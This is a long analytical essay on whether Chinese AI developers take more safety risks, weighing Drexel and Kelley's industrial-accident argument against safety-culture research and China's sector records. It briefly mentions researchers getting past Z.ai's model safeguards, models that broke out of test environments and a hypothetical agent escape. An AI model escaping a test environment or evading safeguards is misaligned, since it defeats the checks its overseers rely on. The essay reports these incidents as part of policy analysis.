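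The marketing explanation has the most support in the announcement. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability. Z.ai compared its scores with those of Mythos 5, announced a programme to audit open-source projects, and said it would add code-auditing functions to its programming product. Another Chinese company, the security firm 360, had already claimed in June that its system matched Mythos. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic, whose decision to withhold Mythos Preview also drew much attention to the model.

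A delay that helps sales can still protect people. The bigger weakness is that, before its partners had finished testing, Z.ai announced how long it would wait. A model has to be able to fail a safety check, so a company that takes the result seriously can't be sure of its release date. Z.ai kept to its date, and Anthropic's researchers then got past the safeguards with simple techniques. For GLM-5.4, Z.ai has said only that it will release the weights later, which leaves it free to wait for a good result.

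## The argument from industrial accidents to AI

The best-known case for expecting carelessness from Chinese AI developers is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in the magazine Foreign Affairs in May 2023. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley wrote it while working at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Drexel and Kelley (2023) took Chernobyl as their model. People in the Cold War feared nuclear war, but the era's worst nuclear disaster came from a badly designed power station and a government that mishandled the accident. They expect something similar with AI, and think the danger of accidents is greatest in China.

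Drexel returned to the subject with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report on how AI could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks and financial meltdowns. In discussing deficient safety cultures, they describe China's AI sector as "uniquely predisposed" to make such risks worse.

### The premises

Neither text numbers its steps, but an argument from industrial accidents to AI developers needs these:

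1. China's industrial safety record is poor.
2. The record reflects a lasting national disposition to give safety little weight.
3. The disposition carries over to new industries.
4. Therefore Chinese AI developers will take more risks than Western ones.

To support the first premise, Drexel and Kelley cite a rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996, toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. They also cite reports that power plants, housing and schools from China's building programme abroad are falling apart. Accident rates would test the premise better than these individual disasters.

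On the second premise, Kelley spoke in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* of a "loose safety culture" in which technological promise outweighs risk almost every time. But Drexel and Kelley give this culture a political cause. They say the state suppresses news of disasters, so the public can't demand change and business owners escape blame, a result they call "disaster amnesia". If they are right, the culture should last only as long as the censorship does, which is a weaker claim than the second premise and easier to defend.

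Drexel and Kelley's main example for the third premise is He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Because he worked in secret and went to prison, his case is poor evidence of what an established company would do. Drexel and Kelley would answer that he was praised in China at first, and that the government turned against him only after an outcry abroad. Drexel and Withers also support the premise with China's record in space and biotechnology.

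The authors' conclusion is broader than the fourth step. They predict catastrophes that start in China, and these depend on how the government responds as well as on what developers do, so the prediction could come true even if Chinese developers were as careful as Western ones.

### Causes that need no culture

In their summary, Drexel and Withers give three reasons for the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe originating in China: the Communist Party's push to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. Drexel and Kelley also stress public optimism about AI.

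None of these causes requires habits to pass from coal mines to software companies. Even if Chinese factories turned out to be as safe as American ones, the government could still press AI companies to catch up, censors could delete reports of an accident, the public could trust the technology too much, and local officials could hide an emergency from Beijing. Evidence against the cultural premises therefore does not rule out these causes, which must be tested separately.

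Drexel has since put more weight on culture. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) compares how diplomacy, industry forums and domestic safety cultures affect catastrophic risk. It identifies China's deficient safety culture as probably the greatest source of danger, despite the government's regulations.

### Does the country behind take more risk?

Drexel and Kelley argue that a challenger accepts more risk than the country it wants to overtake. Their examples are the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in a famine with an estimated 30 million deaths, and the rush into commercial satellite launches that preceded the 1996 rocket crash. Both are cases of haste that ended badly, so they don't show that challengers are generally more reckless. Showing that would also require looking at cases in which challengers were careful and at the risks that leading countries took.

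The AI evidence gives the idea some support, but for companies rather than countries. In the AI Safety Index, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies all fell well short of the three leading American developers. Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that much of the reported safety gap between the two countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but FAR.AI and Concordia AI also found that those two companies' models were the best defended. Falling behind may make a company less careful, or companies with more money and staff may be better at both capability and safety, although lack of money is a poor explanation for Meta.

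Skipping safety tests doesn't save a large developer much money. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, OpenAI might spend $25 million testing a model for dangerous abilities, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it costs to train. People at AI companies told the author that the real burden was complexity and staff time. That $25 million would be almost a quarter of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, so a small company would be much more tempted to skip tests.

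Being ahead doesn't guarantee caution either, because fear of losing a lead can evidently have much the same effect as the wish to gain one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology executives used the threat of China to influence policy. The investor Marc Andreessen, arguing against AI safety regulation, called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of all. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) charges that Americans use a supposed arms race with China to justify dropping risk thresholds that date from the Cold War. Several American developers also loosened their pause pledges because of what competitors might do.

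Chinese policy seems to respond to the country's position. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle between control and growth since 2017 that follows China's view of its own technological and economic standing, and a lasting disposition wouldn't produce such a cycle. Competition inside China also adds pressure. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Chinese experts criticized a scramble among provinces, in which the party secretary of Guangxi declared that the province "cannot be absent" from AI.

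Drexel and Kelley reject the objection that a country behind in AI can't do much damage. They argue that Chinese companies can steal, copy or adapt the leaders' models and strip out the safety features. Their point about capability has held up well, as GLM-5.3's hacking skills showed, though those skills don't prove that Z.ai copied anything.

The catching-up argument, however, is hard to reconcile with Drexel's policy advice. If countries that trail take more risks, a larger American lead might make China more reckless, and Drexel and Withers concede that China's sense of being behind could add to the danger. Yet *Promethean Rivalry* recommends extending the lead as far as possible, because near-equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom. The two positions are consistent only if risk-taking peaks when a country is slightly behind and falls once it is far behind.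 The 2024 report uses the phrase "slightly behind", but neither report's summary offers evidence of such a peak. In the interview, Drexel defended chip restrictions more simply, saying that they keep the most dangerous abilities out of China's reach.

### Can censorship hide AI failures?

After the Wenzhou collision, the authorities buried the wreckage, but nobody can hide an open-weight model in the same way. Anthropic, FAR.AI and the American and British governments have all tested Chinese models and published their faults, and Chinese censors couldn't stop them. Organisations inside China also publish unflattering results, such as Concordia AI's risk scores, which are publicly available online in Chinese and English.

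Censorship can still hide much of what matters about how developers behave. If an agent escaped during a test in Hangzhou, or a company ignored its own safety staff, foreigners could learn of it only from an insider. Kelley points out that whistleblowers have almost no protection in China, and that the authorities harassed and detained people who raised the alarm about SARS and COVID-19. A closed chatbot with mostly Chinese users is also harder to check from abroad than a model with downloadable weights.

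Chinese censors allow some complaints about AI. Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that people can discuss scams and lost jobs, and that the press widely covered a court ruling against a company that had dismissed a worker because AI could do the job. Censors are less tolerant of criticism of the state. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a national cyber identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors might therefore allow a report that a chatbot had helped a fraudster but delete one that blamed a regulator for approving the chatbot.

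Drexel and Kelley's argument is also about learning from accidents, which the openness of AI research makes easier. Chinese engineers can read about American failures, and China's Governance Framework cites models that broke out of test environments. Labenz heard of a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read American safety discussions and report on them every day. But these engineers may not learn about accidents at other Chinese companies.

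Public pressure is harder to replace. Wang describes China as lacking independent digital rights groups, labour unions or public-interest lawyers to turn complaints into demands. Foreign customers and governments can apply some pressure instead, as the bans on DeepSeek show, but they have little reason to act on harms that fall only on people in China.

### Public optimism

Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. Wang gives similar figures from a later KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent for China and 35 percent for the United States.

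The difference in optimism is large, but it concerns the public rather than AI engineers. Drexel and Kelley mention surveys suggesting that engineers at American AI labs worry more about safety than the public does, but they give no matching survey for China. Chinese engineers may also worry more than the Chinese public. Kelley said in the interview that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that the real concern is its causes, including censorship and a loose safety culture. Wang likewise warns against taking Chinese enthusiasm at face value when people can't freely hear opposing views. If censorship causes much of the optimism, we shouldn't count the two as separate reasons for alarm.

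### Crisis management

The argument from crisis management is mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. Officials who fear for their careers hide bad news from their superiors, which lets small accidents grow. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports that contaminated blood was spreading HIV, and at least a million people caught the virus. The government concealed SARS for about four months. It then spent $850 million on a system meant to prevent another cover-up, but still waited until 20 January 2020 to acknowledge that COVID-19 spread between people. By then seven million people had left Wuhan.

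This is the strongest of the added causes, because the same failure recurred after the state had tried to fix it. It also gives Drexel and Kelley a good reply to anyone who cites new Chinese plans for AI emergencies, since the plans after SARS looked good too. The main weakness is that they list authoritarian governments' failures without also counting those governments' successes or democracies' failures, so the list can't show how much worse China would do.

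Nobody has yet seen how Beijing handles an AI disaster. It has moved quickly on smaller matters. Labenz notes that the authorities issued a security warning about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, within weeks of it becoming popular. He also reports that companies are in contact with the internet regulator every week and sometimes every day. This gives bad news a shorter route to Beijing than it had from a hospital in Wuhan, but a company that fears punishment may still withhold it.

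### Warnings from Chinese leaders and scientists

If Chinese society saw new technology as nearly free of risk, as Drexel and Kelley suggest, prominent Chinese warnings about AI would likely be rare. In 2023 Drexel considered the existing warnings peripheral, and Kelley wondered whether China's official support for international standards was "all for show".

Some of the people who have given warnings are prominent in the field. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China. Huang co-wrote a paper on the dangers of human-level AI in 2021 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Zhang told a Chinese conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.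 Most of the statements are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners.

Sincere warnings don't always lead to action. Zhou's lab does a good deal of safety research, but Huang's academy has not been a major producer of it. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, and so has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

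The political warnings have become more specific. In early 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called AI a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that when officials used the phrase about finance, the government tended to take concrete action too. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems to "keep AI under human control". Labenz thinks this made Xi sound more cautious about AI than Vice-President J.D. Vance had in a speech in Europe.

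A sceptic in a discussion that DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum called such talk "completely costless" for a country that is far behind. That objection was fair when Chinese models were weak, but it is less so now that they trail by months. The speeches are still only evidence of what leaders say they want. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that American officials can't take Chinese assurances on trust, but that a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has seriously thought about a risk. The warnings are evidence against the idea that China as a whole is blind to the dangers of AI, but they don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot tests its models properly.

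### The opposite inference

Some commentators draw the opposite conclusion from the same political system. They argue that China will restrain AI more than the United States does, because the Communist Party fears the disorder advanced AI could cause and can stop any company it likes. In the forum discussion, one participant suggested that China might prove "a better steward of our global safety". Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, argued in Time magazine that China takes AI safety seriously and the United States must do the same, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

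The best evidence for this view is from 2023. According to Labenz, the government kept Chinese companies from launching their competitors to ChatGPT for about six months while officials wrote the standards. The delay hurt companies that were already behind, which suggests that the government doesn't always put speed first. Beijing has also banned AI companions for minors.

Drexel and Kelley anticipated the point about regulation and replied that much of it only keeps companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western rivals, and suppresses information that threatens the regime. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports the claim about suppressing information. A body involved in drafting the registration standard also helped to write a set of sample questions that lists advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the researchers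 asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and instead praised the government's work.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), another CNAS report, goes further and calls Chinese AI governance "an instrument of political control". It traces the most serious risks of Chinese AI to the party-state rather than to factory habits, so a better industrial record wouldn't answer this objection. The party also wants AI for surveillance, the military and economic growth, so fear of disorder may lead it to build more powerful AI, as long as the party controls it.

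Still, a rule that began as censorship can later serve another purpose. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2023 against dismissing Chinese regulations as meaningless, and Sheehan describes how regulators used tools they had built for controlling information to regulate companion chatbots and, more recently, AI agents. He adds that the rules didn't dramatically slow innovation. That is good news for supporters of regulation, but it also means that most of China's restraint so far has required relatively little sacrifice.

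The state has been slower to use its power against catastrophic risks. Labenz suggests that Chinese companies left their Seoul promises unfulfilled partly because both they and the government regard setting standards as the government's job. Yet *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that the government had the tools to require safety frameworks and hadn't used them. This arrangement lets companies and the government each wait for the other to act.

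Restraint at home may also do little to protect people elsewhere. Labenz found Chinese officials and researchers relaxed about open weights, partly because they believe the state could remove a dangerous model from Chinese cloud services and find unregistered computers by their electricity use. No other government has that much control over its internet, so a release that Beijing could largely reverse at home would be permanent abroad. A party that mainly fears disorder in China has less reason to prevent harm it expects to fall on foreigners, although a pathogen made with the model's help could also spread to China.

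## Whether a country has one safety culture

The accident argument depends on Chinese AI companies sharing a national attitude to safety. If they do, that attitude should appear in most Chinese industries and change slowly. Researchers have measured attitudes to safety since 1980, first within companies and later across countries. China's accident records provide another test, because they show whether its industries improved together or diverged.

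### The term and its definition

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held an international meeting to review the accident, and its nuclear safety advisers used the term in their summary report. They didn't define it precisely until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which describes it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

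On this definition, a plant needs more than good procedures, because staff can follow them mechanically. Managers have to provide enough people, money and time, and staff have to think about what they are doing and question what looks wrong. The advisers expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so they added a list of questions about visible evidence, reasoning that attitudes can't be observed directly but have effects that can.

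Countries also have a role in the definition, mostly a legal one. The IAEA advisers wrote that legislation sets the national basis for safety culture, and that governments foster a national climate of attention to safety through regulators with enough staff, funding, power and independence. A government can change all of these within a few years, so they are not durable enough to support the accident argument.

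### How well safety climate predicts accidents

Safety climate is easier to measure than safety culture. According to a review by Griffin and Curcuruto, the psychologist Dov Zohar defined safety climate in 1980 as workers' unified picture of safety in their organisation. *Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) compares culture to personality and climate to mood. Culture is more stable, while a questionnaire can capture the climate at a given moment.

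Employees typically rate how far they agree with statements such as "My manager takes action on the safety issues we raise". Researchers check that colleagues broadly agree before averaging the answers for a team or company. Otherwise, if half a crew gave its manager the top mark and the other half the lowest, the average would suggest a middling view that nobody held.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined 90 workplace safety studies of workers ranging from hairdressers to coal miners and nuclear plant staff. They found fewer injuries where the safety climate was better, and the link was stronger for a group's shared perceptions of the climate than for one person's. But most of the studies measured attitudes and accidents at the same time, and many relied on workers' own reports of both. Someone who has been hurt may well rate the employer lower because of the injury.

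An earlier meta-analysis, by Sharon Clarke in 2006, separated studies that measured safety climate first and counted accidents afterwards from those that counted past accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) reports Clarke's effect sizes. The correlation was -0.33 for later accidents and -0.22 for past ones, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring -0.33 gives the share of variation in later accidents that climate accounted for, about 11 percent. That is useful to a safety manager, but other causes, including luck, account for the rest.

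In their own analysis, Beus and colleagues found that a group's injuries predicted its later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. A poor climate is therefore partly a result of accidents as well as a cause. The best single predictor of injuries was whether employees thought management was committed to safety. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, perhaps because managers, equipment and working methods change. If a company's own climate score becomes less predictive over a few years, the safety record of a country's coal mines should predict much less about a software company founded decades later.

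### Comparing safety culture across countries

Researchers usually compare countries using the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored national cultures on several dimensions. Power distance is how far people accept unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with the unfamiliar. The other dimensions used here are collectivism, masculinity (roughly, competitiveness) and short-term orientation. Critics object that one score per country hides large differences between people, and Hofstede's defenders reply that the scores describe only general tendencies.

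Reader and colleagues surveyed air traffic organisations in 17 European countries and analysed answers from 5,176 operational staff, mainly controllers, and 1,230 managers. The questionnaire covered six aspects of safety culture. The table shows average scores out of five for one of them, management's commitment to safety.

| Region | Operational staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.24 | 4.44 |
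| Eastern Europe | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| Western Europe | 3.47 | 3.90 |
| Southern Europe | 2.50 | 4.03 |

Regional differences were large, accounting for between 7 and 23 percent of the variation in people's answers across the six aspects. Hofstede's dimensions accounted for less. Their correlations with the safety scores, using each country's own figures, ran from -0.10 to -0.40, so no single dimension accounted for more than 16 percent of the variation. Answers also differed by rank. Southern European managers rated their own commitment about as highly as Eastern European managers did, but their staff's ratings differed by a point and a half.

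It is hard to tell how much of this is national culture, because each country in the survey had one air traffic organisation, so countries also differed in their employer's managers, budgets and labour disputes. About two thirds of the Southern European operational staff worked for the same organisation, so one unhappy workforce could have lowered the whole region's score. The study collected no accident data, and the researchers warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean unsafe air traffic control.

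Two larger surveys of the same industry had similar results. Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, studied 13,616 staff in 21 European countries and found lower safety culture scores where uncertainty avoidance was higher. They suggest that anxiety about risk makes people rely on protocols and worry about reporting incidents. They also propose adjusting scores for national culture before comparing organisations, because otherwise the same countries will always score badly. Tear, Reader and colleagues (2020), in *Safety culture and power*, studied 13,573 air traffic staff and found a wider gap between managers' and workers' views where power distance was larger.

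China scores 30 out of 100 for uncertainty avoidance on Hofstede's scale, compared with 46 for the United States and 86 for France, and it is among the most long-term oriented countries. These two dimensions had some of the strongest links with safety culture in Europe, and China's position on both would predict a good safety culture. Its high power distance and collectivism point the other way, but their links with safety culture were weaker. Results from European controllers are not a reliable basis for a forecast about China. Still, the most systematic research on national culture and safety doesn't yield the prediction that the accident argument depends on.

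In a 2009 study of the global oil and gas industry, Kathryn Mearns and Steven Yule compared national values with management more directly, using Hofstede's dimensions and workers' views of their managers. Both had some influence on risk-taking, but Mearns and Yule concluded that perceived management commitment and the effectiveness of safety measures mattered more for behaviour and accidents than national values did. Management commitment was also the best predictor in the meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues.

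Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, note that early studies linking power distance to plane accidents also failed to control for national income or severe weather. Poor countries tend to have both high power distance and older aircraft, so power distance could correlate with accidents even if deference in the cockpit had no effect.

### China's record, sector by sector

China's industries have very different records. The coal and chemical figures below are official counts.

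| Sector | Earlier record | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 4.94 deaths per million tonnes (2002) | 0.044 (2021), then 0.094 (2023) |
| Airlines | Three crashes with about 400 deaths (1992–94) | No fatal airliner crash from August 2010 to March 2022, then one with 132 deaths |
| High-speed rail | 40 deaths near Wenzhou (2011) | One death, a driver's, in a 2022 derailment |
| Chemicals | 173 dead or missing at Tianjin (2015) | 78 deaths at Xiangshui (2019); 150 in all chemical accidents in 2021 |
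| Nuclear power | No serious reactor accident since the first plant started up in 1991 | The same |

Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 178 in 2021. Several things changed around the same time. In 2000 the central government set up a mine safety inspectorate separate from the officials responsible for output. From 2005 it ordered local officials to give up their shares in mines, which had given them a reason to overlook violations. It closed many thousands of small mines, where death rates were highest, and machines replaced miners in the larger ones that remained.

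The fall in deaths per tonne exaggerates how much safer the individual miner became, because a mechanised mine produces more coal with fewer people. Some mine owners also hid deaths. For almost three months in 2008, the operators of a mine in Hebei concealed an explosion that had killed more than 30 people, and they paid journalists to keep quiet. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that after Beijing set ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, implausibly many provinces reported totals just under their ceiling.

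But concealment can't explain most of the fall. China mined about 4.1 billion tonnes of coal in 2021, so at the 2002 rate about 20,000 miners would have died that year. Hiding that many deaths would be far harder than hiding 30. The rise by 2023, when an open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia collapsed and killed 53 people, shows that the improvement can partly reverse.

Chinese airlines had a poor safety reputation in the early 1990s. Crashes at Nanjing, Guilin and Xi'an between 1992 and 1994 each killed more than a hundred people. The regulator then tightened supervision and required airlines to analyse flight data for signs of unsafe flying. Boeing and the American aviation authority helped train Chinese staff, and airlines replaced Soviet-built aircraft with Western ones. Passenger numbers rose from about 40 million in 1994 to 660 million in 2019, and for more than 11 years no Chinese airliner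 had a fatal crash.

That run ended in March 2022, when a China Eastern jet dived into a hillside in Guangxi. Investigators issued short updates on the first two anniversaries without giving a cause. An airline system can become very safe, then, while its government remains secretive about accidents. This bears on the accident argument because Drexel and Kelley treat secrecy as the source of carelessness. Secrecy may do less harm in aviation, though, since Chinese airlines and regulators can also learn from investigations published abroad.

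**High-speed rail.** The Wenzhou collision is one of Drexel and Kelley's main examples. Lightning damaged signalling equipment, a train stopped, and another ran into it because the system wrongly showed the track as clear. The government's inquiry blamed faulty design and poor management, and named 54 officials for punishment. The authorities reduced speeds, inspected the network and suspended approvals for new lines. In 2013 they abolished the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the trains, and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

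The network has since grown from under 10,000 kilometres to more than 45,000, without another collision like Wenzhou. China was already using trains based on Japanese and European designs before the crash, so imported technology alone can't explain the improvement. The change of regulator, the slower pace after the crash and better signalling probably all contributed. Passenger safety is also a poor guide to the safety of railway workers. In November 2025 a test train on a conventional line in Kunming killed 11 people working on the track.

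The chemical industry fits the accident argument best. In August 2015 a warehouse in the port of Tianjin exploded. Its owners had used connections to get permits and stored dangerous chemicals much closer to homes than the rules allowed. More than half of the dead were firefighters. Courts jailed dozens of people, and the government announced a programme to move hazardous plants away from cities. Yet in 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu, killed 78 people, a year after national inspectors had listed 13 hazards there.

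The penalties then became harsher. A criminal law amendment in force since March 2021 lets prosecutors charge managers for certain dangerous practices before anyone is hurt, and a revised safety law raised the maximum fine to 100 million yuan. Official deaths in chemical accidents fell from 274 in 2019 to 150 in 2021, partly because there was no other disaster on the scale of Xiangshui. China makes more chemicals than any other country, so it would have many accidents even at an ordinary rate, and the counts are not adjusted for the number of workers or tonnes produced.

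Local officials failed to enforce the old rules, which were not obviously lax, against companies that brought jobs and tax revenue. There are thousands of chemical firms, many of them small, and a warehouse operator can hide what it stores far more easily than an airline can hide a crash.

**Nuclear power.** China had a nuclear regulator by 1984, before its first power reactor. It built its first large commercial plant, at Daya Bay, with French technology and help, and it has invited international teams to review its plants. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the government stopped approving new reactors for over a year and a half while it inspected existing ones. A nuclear safety law took effect in 2018.

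China's lack of core-melt accidents is only limited evidence that its reactors are safe. The world's power reactors have had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). China has accumulated well under 1,000. Even if its reactors were ten times as dangerous as the world average, there would be a fair chance of no such accident so far. How operators handle small faults is better evidence. At Taishan in 2021, a reactor with damaged fuel rods kept running for weeks after the problem became public. The French co-owner said it would have shut the reactor down in France, while the Chinese regulator said the damage was within permitted limits.

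### Boeing and Deepwater Horizon

Safety failures in one industry do not reveal a whole nation's character. The United States had such failures with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the plane software that could repeatedly push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor, and left the software out of pilots' manuals. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. Congressional investigators found in 2020 that Boeing had put cost and schedule pressure on the programme and concealed important information from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

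China's aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA followed two days later, after most other countries. Someone predicting the two regulators' caution from their countries' industrial accident records would have expected the FAA to act first.

American airlines had an extremely good safety record over the same period. Between the crash of a commuter plane near Buffalo in February 2009 and the collision over Washington in January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Boeing and its American customers had the same nationality, industry and regulator, but the regulator supervised the airlines closely and let Boeing partly supervise itself.

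The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* describes safety culture as what people do and decide "when no one is watching". In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Summarising the inquiries into the disaster, the National Academies point to a company culture that focused more on personal safety, such as preventing falls, than on preventing major accidents. Managers were on board on the day of the explosion partly to mark seven years without a serious personal injury. So an organisation can have a good record on one kind of danger and neglect another, even on the same rig.

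The National Academies also cite a regulatory system that could not adequately oversee deepwater drilling. The agency responsible for offshore safety also collected the government's drilling revenue. After the disaster, the US government divided these jobs between separate bodies, much as China did with its railways three years later. BP, the British company drilling the well, hired the rig from a company based in Switzerland. It would be difficult to attribute the disaster to any one country's safety culture.

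### National workplace death rates

Published workplace death rates, taken at face value, suggest that Chinese workers die on the job less often than American or French workers, although many people assume they die far more often.

| Country (2023) | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Who and what the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.2 | Employees of industrial, mining and commercial enterprises |
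| United States | 3.5 | Nearly all workers, including the self-employed; includes road crashes and killings at work |
| France | About 3.6 | Employees in the general social insurance scheme; includes many sudden illnesses at work |

These figures don't measure the same thing. More than a third of American workplace deaths happen in transport, and hundreds a year are homicides. French insurers presume that a death at work was caused by work unless they can show otherwise, so a heart attack at a desk usually counts. Such sudden illnesses, which the American census would normally leave out, make up more than half of the French total.

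The Chinese rate changes with the definition as well. China recorded 21,242 deaths in production accidents of all kinds in 2023, including transport, or 2.9 per 100,000 of its roughly 740 million employed people. That is more than twice the headline rate. The definition has also changed over time. The official total fell from 66,182 deaths in 2015 to 43,062 in 2016 largely because statisticians stopped counting accidents outside business activity.

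Undercounting also affects these rates. Chinese employers and local officials have strong reasons to hide deaths, since a fatal accident can close a business or end a career. Many building workers and farmers have no formal employer to report on their behalf. The American census is harder to evade because it combines death certificates, news reports and government records. But American reporting of non-fatal injuries is poor. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses went unreported. None of the three rates includes most deaths from slow diseases such as black lung, which affects many Chinese miners.

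The true Chinese rate is probably well above 1.2, but the published data can't show how far above, or whether it exceeds the American rate. A better count still wouldn't measure attitudes because, as Beus and colleagues point out, work such as offshore drilling and firefighting is dangerous whatever the safety climate. A country with more miners and builders will have a higher death rate than a country of office workers, even if both take equal care. Rates also differ widely within the West. Germany and the Netherlands report fewer than one death per 100,000 workers by the European Union's standard method.

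### What the spread between sectors implies

A single national disposition would not easily explain this record. By the 2010s, Chinese people could board an airliner or a high-speed train with very little risk, but those living near a chemical warehouse in Tianjin could not count on being safe. The same government ran all three systems, and the people in them had grown up in the same country. Coal mining also became about a hundred times safer per tonne within 20 years, which is faster than a deep-seated national character could change.

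The sectors that improved had a few large operators, regulators with direct authority from Beijing, and accidents that were hard to conceal. Airlines and nuclear plants also had foreign partners and inspectors. The chemical industry consisted mostly of small firms overseen by local governments that depended on them. These conditions explain the differences between sectors better than national culture does, although so many changed together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

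In the early 1950s China's new government organised mass safety inspections in factories and promised to protect workers, though accidents remained common. Around the Great Leap Forward in 1958, many enterprises abolished their safety departments to raise output. The government restored the old policies in the 1960s. Safety rose and fell with political campaigns, which supports Drexel and Kelley's emphasis on the state more than the idea of a lasting national habit.

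Economic development may also explain the worst years. In 1907, 3,242 people died in American coal mines, or about seven per million tonnes, a higher rate than China's in 2002. Few people would conclude that Americans have a lasting disregard for safety. Both countries were industrialising quickly, with many poor workers, many small mines and weak inspection.

Defenders of the national view can reasonably reply, however, that strict regulators and foreign standards suppressed the disposition in aviation and nuclear power without removing it. On this view, small mines before 2000 and chemical warehouses in 2015 show what people do when left alone. AI developers will resemble those sectors if they face little outside pressure over catastrophic risks.

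Yorio, Edwards and Hoeneveld (2019) argue in *Safety culture across cultures* that workers interpret company rules through values they learned in the wider society, which would support this reply. For example, a rule that junior staff should challenge their boss may achieve little where people expect to defer to authority. They cite a research programme covering 951 organisations, which found that organisations' values reflect those of the surrounding society. But they also list management, industry, economic conditions and the labour supply as influences on safety culture, and they do not test their theory against accident rates.

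A construction project shared by Denmark and Sweden comes closer to a fair test. Reader and colleagues describe a study in which Danish workers on the project lost time to injuries at four times the rate of Swedish workers. Safety can therefore differ greatly by nationality even on the same project. But few countries are as culturally similar as Denmark and Sweden, and the researchers traced part of the gap to legislation, job stability and training as well as attitudes.

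Those who believe a country has one safety culture also have to explain why Boeing and the American offshore industry failed when their regulators were weak. If organisations in many countries cut corners when regulators are weak, the forecast for an AI company should depend mainly on who checks its work, and its nationality adds little. To show that nationality adds more, defenders would need to compare Chinese and Western companies with similar technology, money and oversight, and find that the Chinese ones still took greater risks. Death rates from coal mines and chemical plants don't allow that comparison, because Chinese and Western sites have differed in all three.

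## Whether industrial habits carry over to AI

A country's safety record in mines and chemical plants could help forecast how its AI companies behave, but only if something links those industries to AI laboratories, such as shared staff, training, regulators, penalties or managers. Nationality alone isn't enough, because people learn safety habits from colleagues, bring them from earlier jobs, or adopt them when an inspector insists.

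### Links between factories and laboratories

Staff and training carry little industrial safety culture into AI companies in either China or the United States. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, and Anthropic out of OpenAI. Their researchers mostly come from computer science and mathematics, and probably few have worked in a mine. Mining engineers learn about gas and ventilation, which AI researchers have no reason to study.

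Industrial safety and AI mostly have different regulators too. China's Ministry of Emergency Management oversees workplace safety, while the internet regulator approves chatbots. In America, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects factories but doesn't test models. The main overlap is China's industry ministry, which approves new cars and backed the AI commitments of December 2024.

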